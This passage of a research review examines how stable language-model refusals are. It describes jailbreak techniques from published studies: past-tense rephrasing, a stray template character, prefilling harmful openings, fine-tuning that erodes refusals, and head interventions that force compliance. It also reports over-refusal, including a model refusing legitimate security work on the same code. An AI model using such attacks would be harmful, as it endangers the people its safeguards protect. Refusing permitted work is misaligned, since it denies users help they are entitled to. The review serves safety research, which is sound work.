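The correction carried over to requests that were not in the training data, so the model had not just memorized 50 topics. But the model also became much more cautious. With refusals at 5% of the mix, compliance fell to zero and over-refusal rose about sevenfold. This is roughly what we would expect if the model had learned to refuse anything that resembled the new examples, rather than that tense is irrelevant. The borderline test used requests on the same topics as the harmful ones, not ordinary history questions, so it can't show whether the model also became more likely to refuse requests just because they were in the past tense.

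### Where the effect stands in newer models

Said and Sani (*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, 2025) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They wrote 60 prompts about harms familiar in Nigeria, such as exam cheating, tax evasion and tampering with utility meters, and phrased each one in English and Hausa and in several time frames. The models gave unsafe replies to 84.4% of the prompts in the past tense, 60.0% in the present and 42.8% in the future, and this order was the same for each model.

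The effect had therefore not disappeared by the end of 2025. However, a rate of 60% for direct requests is much higher than the 0% or 1% that most models showed on JailbreakBench in 2024. Said and Sani's prompts may have been milder, or their judge, which used a strict rubric, may have been harsher. Either way, the experiment mostly tested requests that these models were already inclined to answer, so it does not show how they treat past-tense versions of requests that they firmly refuse. The future tense increased compliance in 2024 but decreased it in 2025, so the only finding the two studies share is that questions about the past get more unsafe answers than questions about the future.

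The effect of translation also varied. Of 259 replies that were safe in English, 35 became unsafe in Hausa. But Claude Opus 4.5 was safer in Hausa overall, while GPT-5.1 was clearly less safe. This agrees with what Zhou and colleagues found for Chinese.

For the models of 2026, the evidence is less direct. *PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) reports a past-tense effect in image generators, again with a weaker effect for the future tense. *JailMeter* (2026) re-evaluated 11 attack methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that the attacks generally succeeded less often on the newer ones. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tests single persuasive rewordings, which add an argument for complying but don't change the tense. These succeeded in 0.42% of attempts on Claude Fable 5, 3.00% on Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.63% on Claude Fable 5.1. A single rewording now rarely gets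 past a leading model's refusal, but Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5, so a newer version isn't always more resistant.

Retests that reuse a published test set can also give misleading results, because the prompts and any discussion of them can enter the training data of later models, and developers can train on them deliberately. A model might then refuse the published past-tense questions and still answer new ones. It could also do worse on the published wording than on new versions of the same scenario, perhaps because its training data included transcripts in which another model complied. A good retest would include unpublished rewordings.

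### Harmless requests that models refuse in one phrasing

Researchers have paid less attention to cases where a small change makes a model refuse a harmless request. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) call it semantic confusion when a model accepts one phrasing of a harmless request but refuses a close paraphrase. They took 2,000 prompts from existing test sets, generated five paraphrases of each, and filtered the results to about 10,000 prompts. Llama 2 13B refused 62.2% of them. Apart from the smaller Llama 2 model, the other models refused between 1.9% (Qwen 2.5 7B) and 8.15% (OpenAI's o3).

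To measure confusion, they compared each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the model had accepted, and gave each pair a score:

score = 0.4 × drift + 0.1 × probability shift + 0.5 × perplexity contrast.

Drift is the distance between the model's numerical representations of the tokens in the two prompts. Probability shift is the difference in the probabilities the model assigned to those tokens, and perplexity contrast is the difference in how hard each whole prompt is for the model to predict. The confusion rate is the share of refused prompts whose average score is at least 0.75. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost the same share of prompts, 4.65% and 4.66%, but their confusion rates were 40.88% and 0.40%.

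These rates are not flip rates, because the five accepted prompts are the nearest available ones and need not be paraphrases of the refused prompt. The score also rises when the model processes two prompts more differently, and that difference could be the reason for the different verdicts as easily as a sign that the verdicts conflict. Zhou and colleagues' direct count of harmless prompts that flipped to refusal when reworded is easier to interpret.

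Anonto and colleagues report that, among Mistral 7B's paraphrases with similar meaning to the original but different words, the model refused 9.8% of those that automatic safety classifiers scored as riskier and 6.4% of those scored as less risky. A surface heuristic based on alarming words would produce a difference in this direction, but the counts are small, at about 18 refusals against 11.

Stating a benign purpose can make a model more likely to refuse. *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more*, a short blog post, describes a task in which four models had to turn harmful queries into harmless ones of the same length and technical level. Adding “for AI safety research” increased refusals in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the task. A research purpose should, if anything, make helping more acceptable. But people who want harmful content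 also claim to be researchers, and a model that has seen many such claims in training may treat the phrase as a warning sign. That would be a surface heuristic with some basis in fact. The test used only 100 items and three runs, so the result is only suggestive.

### An unrelated change in the environment

A model working as an agent also reads material the user never typed, such as files and tool output. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how this can matter. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, used Claude Mythos Preview to look for security flaws in more than fifty of its own code repositories. Anthropic supplied the model without the additional safeguards it puts on its public models, so Cloudflare attributes the refusals it encountered to the model itself.

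In one case, Mythos Preview refused to look for vulnerabilities in a project. It later agreed to the same task after an irrelevant change to the project's environment, although the code was the same. In another case, it found and confirmed several serious memory bugs but refused to write a demonstration exploit, a program that proves a flaw is usable. It gave a different answer when the same request was framed differently.

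Cloudflare describes individual cases and gives no rates. It also mentions that results for the same request could vary between runs, so the change in outcome after the environment changed may have been due to chance. Testing whether the environment had an effect would require many runs in both environments.

In security research, the reasons for helping and for refusing are also often closely balanced. A demonstration exploit is useful to both the code's owner and an attacker, and the model has limited means of checking which one it is working for. A small irrelevant change could therefore tip the decision even in a model that weighs these reasons sensibly. Cloudflare considers the model's refusals real but too inconsistent to serve as a complete safety boundary, and it argues that a public model with these abilities needs additional safeguards.

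### How many refusals are unstable

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) provides rates for a large set of milder requests. In August 2026, Jordan sent 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets to six models, once each. Of these, 7,063 were benign or controversial and the rest were harmful. Whenever two judge models agreed that a model had refused a benign or controversial prompt, Jordan sent the identical prompt four more times. A prompt counted as "movable" if the judges agreed on at least three of the four new replies and those included at least one refusal and one non-refusal.

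Few prompts met this standard. The count ranged from 9 for GPT-5.6 sol to 144 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Among refused prompts that could be classified, the share was 1.9% for GPT-5.6 sol and 9.0% to 15.0% for the other models.

These counts are lower bounds, because the screening began with a single attempt. A prompt that a model refuses only some of the time may well have got an answer on that attempt, and Jordan would then not have repeated it. If a model refuses a prompt with probability p each time, and the judges always agree, the probability that the screening finds it is

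p × [1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴].

The first factor is the chance of a refusal on the first attempt, and the bracket is the chance that the next four replies are mixed. Their product is 0.44 for p = 0.5 and 0.12 for p = 0.2. So the screening would miss more than half of the prompts that a model refuses half the time, and almost nine in ten of those it refuses one time in five.

Disagreement between the judges hides more of the movable cases, since the judges disagree most often on borderline replies. When Jordan applied the most permissive rule for disputed replies, the movable share rose to between 21.8% and 34.5%, depending on the model. Jordan advises treating the shares as rough orders of magnitude and not using them to rank the models.

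The screening also only repeated prompts and did not reword them, so it measures something like a noise floor for over-refusal. A refusal that survives repetition could still flip under a paraphrase. But if a model refuses the same prompt five times out of five, the decision is probably not a near-tie, and under Jordan's main rule, most of the refusals of harmless requests that could be classified were this consistent.

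Two of Jordan's side results affect how to read other studies. The provider's classifier blocked 794 prompts to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused 790, so about half of the refusals a user would see did not come from the model. As with o1's filter, a flip caused by this classifier is not evidence of what the model learned from safety training. Jordan also compared the judges with a program that looks for typical refusal openings. GPT-5 mini's refusal rate was 32.8% according to the program and 20.9% according to the judges, because the model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered. For Opus 5, whose refusals are more conversational, the program's rate was 7.0% and the judges' was 11.5%. Anonto and colleagues identified refusals with a similar phrase search, so their counts may have similar errors.

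### What the request asks for

Most of the movable prompts asked for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send. For 265 of them, Jordan obtained a rewritten version that asked for an explanation of the same topic, and sent each rewritten version four times. Of these, 263 were never refused. Jordan calculates that only about 29 would have avoided refusal all four times if the rewriting had made no difference. Counting every disputed reply as a refusal lowers the 263 to 257.

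The original prompts came from the benign and controversial sets, so this result does not cover dangerous requests. It is closer to the second half of the two-sided test, in which the meaning changes and the reply should change with it. A model that refused whenever a certain topic came up would have kept refusing, because the topic stayed the same. The change was in whether the answer would give the user the means to act, which is morally relevant.

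Jordan did not run a control in which the paraphrase still asked for the usable content. The prompts were unstable to begin with, so a slight change in wording might have been enough to change the responses, and the rewriting may have removed some alarming words along with the request for instructions. Still, ordinary paraphrasing should make some prompts more likely to be refused, as it did in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. Nearly all of the 265 prompts moved in the same direction, which is hard to explain unless the models were responding to the kind of help requested, or to something closely tied to it.

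This may also explain part of the past-tense effect. When a request for instructions is rephrased as a question about what people used to do, it looks like a request for an explanation, and models seem to give explanations much more readily than they supply something usable. If so, the decision to answer may be defensible in many cases, and the error comes later, when the model includes details that an explanation didn't need. The o1 models' reasoning summaries fit this reading. A direct test would be to ask for explanations of the same harmful topics in the present tense and see whether compliance rises as much.

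Haiku 4.5 refused requests about equally often whether the result would benefit other people or just the user. Jordan compared 88 pairs of requests that differed only in this respect, and the model refused 74.8% of the versions that would benefit others and 76.5% of the self-serving ones. Since a user can claim any beneficiary, ignoring the claim may be sensible.

### What came earlier in the conversation

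Jordan's main experiment kept the wording of the request fixed and changed the turn before it. It used the door-in-the-face technique from social psychology, in which someone makes a large request, is refused, and then asks for something smaller. Jordan wrote 60 small requests, each for one negative opinion about a kind of institution, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about its known problems. The larger version of that request was for a ranking of every agency, presented as objective fact, and a statement that anyone who disagreed was a fool. As a control, some conversations opened instead with a neutral factual question, such as what services advertising agencies offer. The table shows the percentage of times each model answered the small request, with each item repeated ten times.

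| Model | No earlier turn | After a neutral question | After the larger request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3 | 10.8 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 17.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.3 | 32.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3 | 4.7 | 37.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 0.3 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8 | 41.0 | 43.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0 | 11.5 | 51.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
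| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2 | 3.7 | 12.0 |

The larger request made four of the Claude models more willing to answer and made Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro less willing. The changes in the other two models were not statistically significant. Opus 5 had often answered part of the larger request instead of refusing it, but its willingness to answer still rose by 34 points when only the conversations with a refusal are counted.

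The neutral question is the better example of a trivial perturbation, because what advertising agencies do has no bearing on whether a model should give an opinion about one. It reduced compliance in all nine models, by an average of 17.8 points. Jordan found no such reduction with refused requests from the public test sets, so the effect may be specific to this type of opinion question.

In another control, the model first refused a large request on an unrelated topic. This made Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 more likely to answer the small request and five other models significantly less likely. Every model complied more often after the related large request than after the unrelated one, although the difference was very small in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

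Jordan suggests that a model tends to continue the policy it stated in its previous reply. A model that has just declined to present a ranking as objective fact can offer a single opinion without contradicting itself, but if it has just declined to write a harmful text, a shorter version falls under the same refusal. This would explain why the technique produced no significant gain on the public test sets, where most refused requests were for usable content. Jordan infers this mechanism from behavior alone, and the mechanism does not explain the differences between model families.

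On these opinion questions, the reply depended heavily on the preceding conversation. This is less alarming than it sounds, because naming a complacent advertising agency does little harm and the models' main reason for refusing was that they would be guessing. Safety training may give little guidance on such questions, which would let the context determine the reply.

### Roles in the system prompt

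Refusals seem steadier when a system prompt describes the user. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to predict whether its reply to a request would change if they removed part of the input. For refusals, that part was a system prompt that gave the user a role, such as a helper in an after-school homework program or a certified sex-education teacher. Another model wrote these roles to push the assistant toward refusing or complying.

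Guo and colleagues needed many training examples in which the role made a difference, but they report that refusals were "highly stable across system prompts" and that the intervention turned an answer into a refusal extremely rarely. They give no rate, and the finding concerns one model with 8 billion parameters. But this stability made their experiment harder, so they had no incentive to overstate it.

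Whether this stability is desirable depends on the request. A detailed question about sexual health might deserve a different reply for a user who works with young children than for one who trains adult educators. A model that always ignored such roles would pass the test for irrelevant changes but fail the one for relevant changes. The roles also described the user, not the assistant, so the result doesn't test the persona account, which predicts flips when the model starts to play someone other than the usual assistant.

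## Changes of template, formatting and style

The roles in Guo and colleagues' experiment were ordinary sentences, which a model can take into account like any others. The chat template around such sentences has almost no content, so a refusal that depends on the template looks like the result of a surface heuristic. But the model may also use the template's markers to identify who is about to speak, which is more plausibly relevant to whether it should refuse.

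### From messages to a single string

Suppose a developer has set up a cooking assistant and a user asks it how long to boil an egg. The software joins the following pieces in order.

| Piece of the string | Source |
|---|---|
| Marker that opens the system turn | template |
| "You help people cook." | developer |
| Marker that ends the system turn, then one that opens the user's turn | template |
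| "How long should I boil an egg?" | user |
| Marker that ends the user's turn | template |
| Marker that opens the assistant's turn, often containing the word "assistant" | template |

The model's internal state at each position depends only on the text up to that point, so its states at the markers before the user's message cannot reflect the request. The markers after the message are the same for every request, but the model's states at those positions may hold a good deal of information about what the user asked.

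Safety training raises the probability of a suitable refusal when a request x appears in the template used in training, T(x). It does not directly set the probability of refusal when x appears alone or in a different template, T′(x), though a model may well generalize to those cases.

Some templates also describe the model. The Qwen template in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) includes a system turn that identifies the model as Qwen, a helpful assistant created by Alibaba Cloud. Removing the whole template removes this description along with the formatting.

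Users rarely control the template, because the provider's software adds it. But some commercial services continue raw text or let the user write the start of the reply, and *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), which evaluated 32 models, warns that this is risky.

### A stray character at the end of the template

Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, describe an effect they discovered through a mistake in another experiment. They added one character with no meaning of its own to the end of the template, just before the reply. They tested eight open models of 6 to 8 billion parameters on 100 harmful requests, and counted a reply as harmful if it contained none of the stock refusal phrases on a list.

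Vicuna's rate of harmful replies rose from 3% to 100%, Guanaco's from 36% to 100%, ChatGLM's from 8% to 62% and Mistral's from 21% to 58%. Falcon (73% to 84%) and MPT (15% to 21%) changed much less. Llama 3 went from 0% to 3%, and Llama 2 stayed at 0%. Lin and colleagues read 80 of the replies and found that the phrase search had misjudged six, some of them gibberish. Neither that error rate nor ordinary sampling noise could produce a jump like Vicuna's.

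Lin and colleagues suspected that the stray character prompted the models to begin a numbered list, and the first token of a reply often determines the rest. The software that splits text into tokens merges common characters with their neighbors, so this character, though very frequent, seldom forms a token by itself. In a sample of web text, the token that most often followed it was a number. None of the models began a reply with a number when the template was intact, but many did once the character was added.

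Llama 2 resisted the perturbation because it began every reply with that same character anyway, so the researchers had only supplied what it was about to write. To test this, they fine-tuned two copies of Vicuna on the same 1,000 general instructions, adding the character to the front of the examples for one copy. That copy gave harmful replies 23% of the time under the perturbation, compared with 99% for the other copy. Nothing about harm differed between the two training sets. Even the more resistant copy remained vulnerable to other punctuation.

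This flip is hard to interpret as a judgment about the request. A habit from pretraining displaced the refusal, and models whose own habits happened to accommodate the character stayed safe. How easily the refusals failed is still significant, because the same character only slightly reduced Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics.

These models are now old, and later work has looked at the template as a whole. *ChatBug* traces a common vulnerability to the rigid format that templates impose. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, removed parts of the template from three small models. The table shows what percentage of the harmful requests in the HarmBench test set each model answered.

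| Model | Full template | Without boundary markers | Without role markers | Request alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.2 | 16.4 | 22.3 | 35.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.6 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 14.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 17.7 | 32.4 | 48.8 | 32.1 |

All three models complied more when part of the template was missing, but they still declined at least half of the requests in every condition. If the models simply refused whenever the markers were present, they would comply most when given only the request. Only Llama shows that pattern. Gemma and Qwen complied more with a template that lacked its role markers than with no template, perhaps because a half-broken format is stranger than plain text.

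Safety training can make a model's safety depend on the template. Liu and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek on three sets of harmful requests. Before safety training, the model replied safely 46.4% of the time with the template and 45.2% without it. After supervised fine-tuning on safe replies, the figures were 90.2% and 77.4%. Training widened the gap from 1.2 to 12.8 points, but the improvement without the template was still about three quarters as large as the improvement with it.

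They then added a second training term, which required the model to also produce the safe reply to each example while a mask kept it from attending to the template. Together with harmless examples containing alarming words, this cut the gap to 3.6 points. The same supervised method barely helped Qwen3-4B, whose gap fell from 15.8 points to 12.9. A reinforcement-learning version reduced that model's gap more, from 13.5 points to 5.4.

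### Fine-tuning in one format and testing in another

Companies often fine-tune a finished assistant for their own tasks, and this can weaken its refusals even when the new examples are harmless. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested how much this weakening depends on the template. They trained Llama 2 7B on school mathematics problems in five templates. Two were plain text, and three used the model's chat markers. One of those three also included a safety prompt telling the model to be helpful but safe. After training, they sent the model 400 direct harmful requests. GPT-4 scored each reply for harm from 1 to 5, and only replies that scored 5 counted as harmful.

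| Template during fine-tuning | Before fine-tuning, same template (%) | After, same template (%) | After, tested with the safety prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal plain text | 11.8 | 40.1 | 0.4 |
| Plain-text instruction format (Alpaca) | 16.3 | 57.5 | 0.1 |
| Chat markers only | 2.8 | 11.0 | 1.1 |
| Chat markers around the Alpaca format | 4.8 | 46.4 | 1.0 |
| Chat markers and safety prompt | 0.0 | 18.1 | 18.1 |

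The last row is surprising because fine-tuning with the safety prompt in place damaged safety under that prompt far more than fine-tuning without it. The model had seen thousands of examples in which it read the prompt and then did as the user asked, which may have weakened the prompt's association with refusing. Lyu and colleagues therefore recommend leaving the safety prompt out of fine-tuning and adding it afterwards.

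The model's new skill in mathematics carried over to another format much more than its new readiness to comply with harmful requests did. After fine-tuning with only chat markers, it solved 33% of the problems in that template and 30% with the safety prompt, where it had solved 7% before fine-tuning.

But the safety prompt is an instruction as well as a format, so the last column mixes two effects. Comparisons without it show that a mismatch between training and testing formats is not protective in itself. The model trained on the wrapped Alpaca format answered 46.4% of harmful requests in that format but only 8.1% with chat markers alone. The model trained with chat markers alone, however, answered more harmful requests in the wrapped Alpaca format (20.5%) than in its own (11.0%).

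With chat markers only, adding harmful requests with safe replies to the training data reduced harmful compliance on the direct requests from 11% to 0.25%. It helped less on 100 requests that Lyu and colleagues wrote to open like a mathematics problem and end by asking for something harmful. Compliance on these fell from 22% to 14%, still above the 4% measured before any fine-tuning.

Budathoki and colleagues found a related effect in distillation, where a small model learns to imitate a larger one. They trained the small models on harmless instructions and tested them in their normal chat template. On SORRY-Bench, Gemma's compliance with harmful requests rose from 16% to 51% after distillation with the template, but only to 19% after distillation without it. The Gemma model distilled with the template also became less safe when tested without it, complying 72% of the time, compared with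 20% for the original model.

The paper concludes that the small model's template is the main cause. Its control makes that doubtful, because Gemma complied only 18% of the time when it used the template and its teacher did not. Nearly all of the loss of safety behavior occurred only when both models used the template.

How well a repair method restores lost refusals can also depend on format. In *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026), one existing method left Llama 2 complying with 3.1% of harmful requests when the defender used the same template as the damaging fine-tuning, and 46.3% when the defender used raw text.

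### Where the model reads its decision

In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of six open models to see which part of the input the refusal comes from. They compared the user's instruction with the markers between the instruction and the reply, which they call the template region.

Their method relies on attention heads, which let one position in the string draw on earlier ones. Each earlier position supplies a vector, called its value, and the head takes a weighted sum of these vectors. For harmful requests, many heads at the last position before the reply shifted weight from the instruction to the template. One head in Llama 3 8B attended to the noun "tea" in a harmless request but to the template word "assistant" in a harmful one.

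Attention weights do not establish what causes a decision, so Leong and colleagues intervened in the computation:

1. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same length in tokens, so that every position had a counterpart.
2. They ran the harmless request and saved the value vectors.
3. They ran the harmful request, but replaced its vectors in one region with the harmless ones. The other region kept its original vectors, and they never altered the last position.
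4. They scored the internal state at the last position by how far it lay along the line from the average harmful request to the average harmless one. This score separated the two kinds of request with about 99% accuracy.
5. They repeated the replacement for more and more heads, beginning with the most influential.

They express the effect as a share of the distance between the two requests:

effect = (score after replacement − harmful score) / (harmless score − harmful score).

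An effect of 0 means that the replacement did nothing, and 1 means that the state ended up where the harmless request would have put it. Replacing vectors in the template region for a few heads had a large effect, while replacing them in the instruction had a small one. In most models, a wide gap remained no matter how many heads were included.

Leong and colleagues also kept up the replacement in the template region while the model wrote its reply. The models then complied with harmful requests about as often as they did under specialized attacks, or more often, although the text of the request had not changed. Llama 3, which resisted most of the attacks, gave way here as well. (This requires control over the model's internal states, which users of a hosted model do not have.)

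They call the dependence a shortcut, but the experiment shows only where the last position gets its information, not what that information is about. By the time the model reaches the template region, it has processed the whole request, and the states there may already contain a verdict on it. In step 3, altering the instruction leaves that verdict in place, while altering the template overwrites it. A model that understood the request perfectly and stored its conclusion at the assistant's marker would give the same result.

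Other measurements in the paper suggest that something like this happens. In Llama 3, a signal of harm could be read from the template positions. It rose sharply in the model's middle layers when an attack failed but stayed weak when one succeeded. Detectors built from these positions could also recognize harmful content in the first 50 tokens of a reply. Leong and colleagues used one to monitor replies as the model generated them, and strengthened the harm signal whenever it crossed a threshold. This cut Gemma 2 9B's compliance from 94.3% to 11.9% under an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) likewise finds that a model's assessment of harm is clearest at the assistant's marker, including when researchers insert the marker partway through a reply.

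The template region creates a bottleneck. If a model checks for harm mainly at one point, anything that disturbs that point can defeat the refusal, no matter how well the model understood the request. This is more consistent with a model that has a value weakly connected to its behavior than with one that reacts to the markers alone.

### Lists, poems and other styles

Users also ask for particular formats, such as a list or a poem. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, took 2,134 harmful requests from seven benchmarks and used GPT-4o to remove the words that only specified a style. For example, "Create a list of healthy snacks" would become "healthy snacks". They sent both versions to 36 models, and 32 complied more often with the full request. Mistral models showed the largest difference, while Gemma and Llama models showed little difference or even complied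 more often with the shortened request.

However, shortening the prompt also changes the request somewhat. "Healthy snacks" names a topic without asking for anything, and a model could reasonably reply with a definition or a question. Some of the difference may come from restoring the request, as with the change from instructions to explanations in Jordan's experiment. Xiao and colleagues report that the effect also appeared when they added artificial style phrases in a separate test.

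They then measured how much attention each model paid to the style words compared with the topic words, leaving out GPT-4o mini, whose internals are not public. Models that attended more to the style words tended to show a larger effect, but the rank correlation was a moderate 0.456, which leaves most of the variation between models unexplained. The length of the style phrase also correlated with the effect, but model size and release date did not. For the OLMo models, whose training data is public, the style phrases that led to compliance shared more word pairs with the ordinary instructions in that data.

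A fine-tuning experiment gives better evidence of a cause. Xiao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 harmless instructions, phrased as requests for lists in one version and for poems in another. They tested each model on harmful requests in several styles. Compliance rose sharply when the test style matched the training style. Mixing in instructions without a style phrase reduced the rise. Training on lists weakened safety the most overall, including on requests in other styles, and training on varied styles weakened it the least.

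The style phrase had almost the same effect at the beginning of the instruction as at the end, so the model had learned more than a reaction to a fixed opening. It seems to have associated a kind of task, such as writing a poem, with complying. This is more abstract than a rule about a particular token, but it is still a surface heuristic with respect to harm.

Their remedy, SafeStyle, adds 50 harmful requests with safe replies to 10,000 harmless instructions and writes the 50 in the same style as the rest. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on poems increased harmful compliance by 39 percentage points. Adding 50 safety examples in their original wording limited the increase to 17 points, while adding them in poem style reduced compliance to 1.5 points below its level before fine-tuning. Across three models and six styles, SafeStyle always left compliance below its starting level. Lyu and colleagues'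 remedy, adding a safety prompt after fine-tuning, was less effective. With it, harmful compliance in Llama 3.1 still rose by 31 points after training on legal documents.

The fact that 50 examples are enough suggests that the model already had most of what it needed to recognize the harm, and only had to learn to refuse harmful requests written as poems too. It might instead have learned to refuse poems that contain alarming words. Xiao and colleagues checked the quality of its replies to ordinary instructions, but that would not show whether it had begun to refuse harmless poems on dark subjects.

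### A habit or a character

Models mostly still refuse without the template, which is evidence against the idea that it merely triggers a habit of refusing. Before any fine-tuning, Llama 2 gave fully harmful replies to only 12% and 16% of direct requests in Lyu and colleagues' two plain-text formats. Other triggers, such as alarming words, could explain the remaining refusals, but a habit with enough triggers becomes hard to distinguish from a rule about harm.

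The role markers give some support to the other reading, that the model uses the template to identify which character is speaking. In each of Budathoki and colleagues' three models, removing the role markers increased compliance more than removing the markers that only show where a turn begins or ends. The stray character and the lists are evidence against this reading, because neither indicates who is speaking. The reading could be extended to treat 1,000 obedient lists as portraying an obedient character, but it would then fit almost any result of fine-tuning.

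Existing experiments usually change the chat-template markers and the identity of the speaker together. Separating their effects would take four conditions, in which the speaker is either the usual assistant or, say, a character in a play, and is introduced with either the normal markers or ordinary prose. If refusals are a habit triggered by the markers, they should appear with either speaker when the markers are present, whereas if they are part of the assistant's character, they should appear whenever the assistant is speaking, with or without the markers. In the second case, the rest of the assistant's manner should also depend on the speaker, even in conversations about harmless topics.

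The same four conditions should include requests like the two almond cakes, which differ in danger but not in form. If a model lost its assistant's manner but still declined to bake for the allergic guest, that would be a problem for both readings, because its concern about harm would depend on neither the markers nor the character.

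## Refusal in the first words of the answer

In Lin and colleagues' experiment, a stray character that changed the first token of the reply was enough to undo Vicuna's refusals. If alignment is shallow, refusals normally depend on the reply's opening, so a trivial perturbation that changes the opening can flip a refusal even if it doesn't change how the model represents the request.

### How an opening commits the rest

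The probabilities for each new token depend on the request and on all the tokens already drawn, so the probability of a whole reply y to a request x is a product:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A model cannot delete a token once it has written it. Suppose someone asks for an almond cake for a guest with a nut allergy, and the reply begins "Preheat the oven to 180 degrees". Most texts that start this way go on to give a recipe, so a model trained to continue text coherently will probably give one too. If the reply begins "I'm sorry, but your guest", a warning is much more likely.

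Let a be the chance that a reply opens with a refusal, r the chance that the finished reply refuses after such an opening, and s the chance that it refuses after any other opening. Then

P(refusal) = a·r + (1 − a)·s.

A model's refusal rate depends on a, the probability that its answer opens with a refusal, and on r and s, the probabilities that it ultimately refuses after a refusing or a compliant opening. A perturbation that affects only the opening changes the refusal rate by the change in a, multiplied by (r − s). Suppose r = 0.99 and a typo lowers a from 0.98 to 0.60. In a model that rarely refuses after starting to comply (s = 0.05), the refusal rate falls from 97% to 61%. In a model that usually does (s = 0.90), it falls from 99% to 95%. The drop is about ten times as large in the first model.

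### Comparing two models position by position

To find out where safety training has had its effect, researchers compare the safety-trained ("aligned") model with the base model it came from. Both models receive the same request and the same partial answer, and each gives a probability to every possible next token v. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

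D_KL(aligned || base) = Σᵥ π_aligned(v | x, y₍<t₎) × ln [π_aligned(v | x, y₍<t₎) / π_base(v | x, y₍<t₎)].

The result is in nats, the unit that goes with the natural logarithm, and it is 0 when the models agree exactly.

As a toy case, suppose a reply can open only with a refusal or an answer, and training raises the chance of a refusal from 5% to 98%. The divergence between the models before and after training at that position is 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.05) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.95) ≈ 2.92 − 0.08 = 2.84 nats. If the two models later assign probabilities of 90% and 88% to a token, with one alternative, the divergence there is only 0.002 nats.

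Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, plotted this divergence for Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. They had a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without working safeguards write a harmful answer to each of the 330 harmful instructions in the HEx-PHI test set, then measured the divergence at each token of these answers. It was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. After a few tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models continued it much as their base models would have.

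### A refusal opening for an untrained model

Llama 2's chat version began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the HEx-PHI instructions, and Gemma's began with "I am unable" for 96.7%. To test how much of the models' safety came from these stock phrases, Qi and colleagues started the base models' replies with them and let the base models write the rest. The table shows the percentage of replies that GPT-4 judged harmful.

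| Base model | No fixed opening | "I apologize" | "I am unable" | "I apologize, but I cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.6 | 14.4 | 8.1 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 85.4 | 14.1 | 3.9 | 1.0 |

The safety-trained versions scored 0% and 2.1% without a fixed opening. An opening of about five words made a model without safety training look about as safe as one with it. The apology alone worked less well, presumably because people also apologize before doing what someone asked.

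This shows that pretraining already teaches a model how to finish a refusal, and that safety training could succeed on ordinary tests by teaching it only how to start one. It doesn't show that safety training is a trivial matter of adding a phrase. The researchers chose the harmful requests and put the phrase in front of every reply; the same phrase would probably have made the base model decline to explain how to boil an egg. A safety-trained model has to produce the phrase for the right requests, so an effect that is shallow in the output can still depend on a good deal of processing of the input. (The philosopher Raphaël Millière also calls alignment shallow, but means that models lack the capacity to deliberate about conflicting norms.)

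### When the answer begins otherwise

Qi and colleagues then did the reverse, giving the safety-trained Llama 2 the opening tokens of a harmful answer and letting it continue. It produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases after 5 tokens and 57.0% after 40, compared with almost none when it wrote the whole answer itself.

They illustrate the problem with an extreme case. Suppose training reduces the probability of a harmful answer's first token to 0 but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 1. The probability of the whole answer is 0 × 1 = 0, so the model passes every test in which it writes the reply itself. Such tests wouldn't reveal that the model would still complete the harmful answer if it were given the first token.

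Further training can undo refusals by changing the model's predictions for the same first few tokens. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights and to 87.9% after six. Its predictions changed most for the first tokens of the answer.

### Training a model to recover

If the missing ability is turning back from a bad start, examples of turning back should supply it. Qi and colleagues built 256 sets of a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. In half of the training cases the model learned to refuse immediately, and in the other half it learned to refuse after the first k tokens of the harmful answer, with k anywhere from 1 to 100. Ordinary requests with the model's own earlier replies kept the rest of its behavior in place. The quantity to minimize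 was

0.2 × E[−log π(r | x, h₍≤k₎)] + 0.8 × E[−log π(y′ | x′)],

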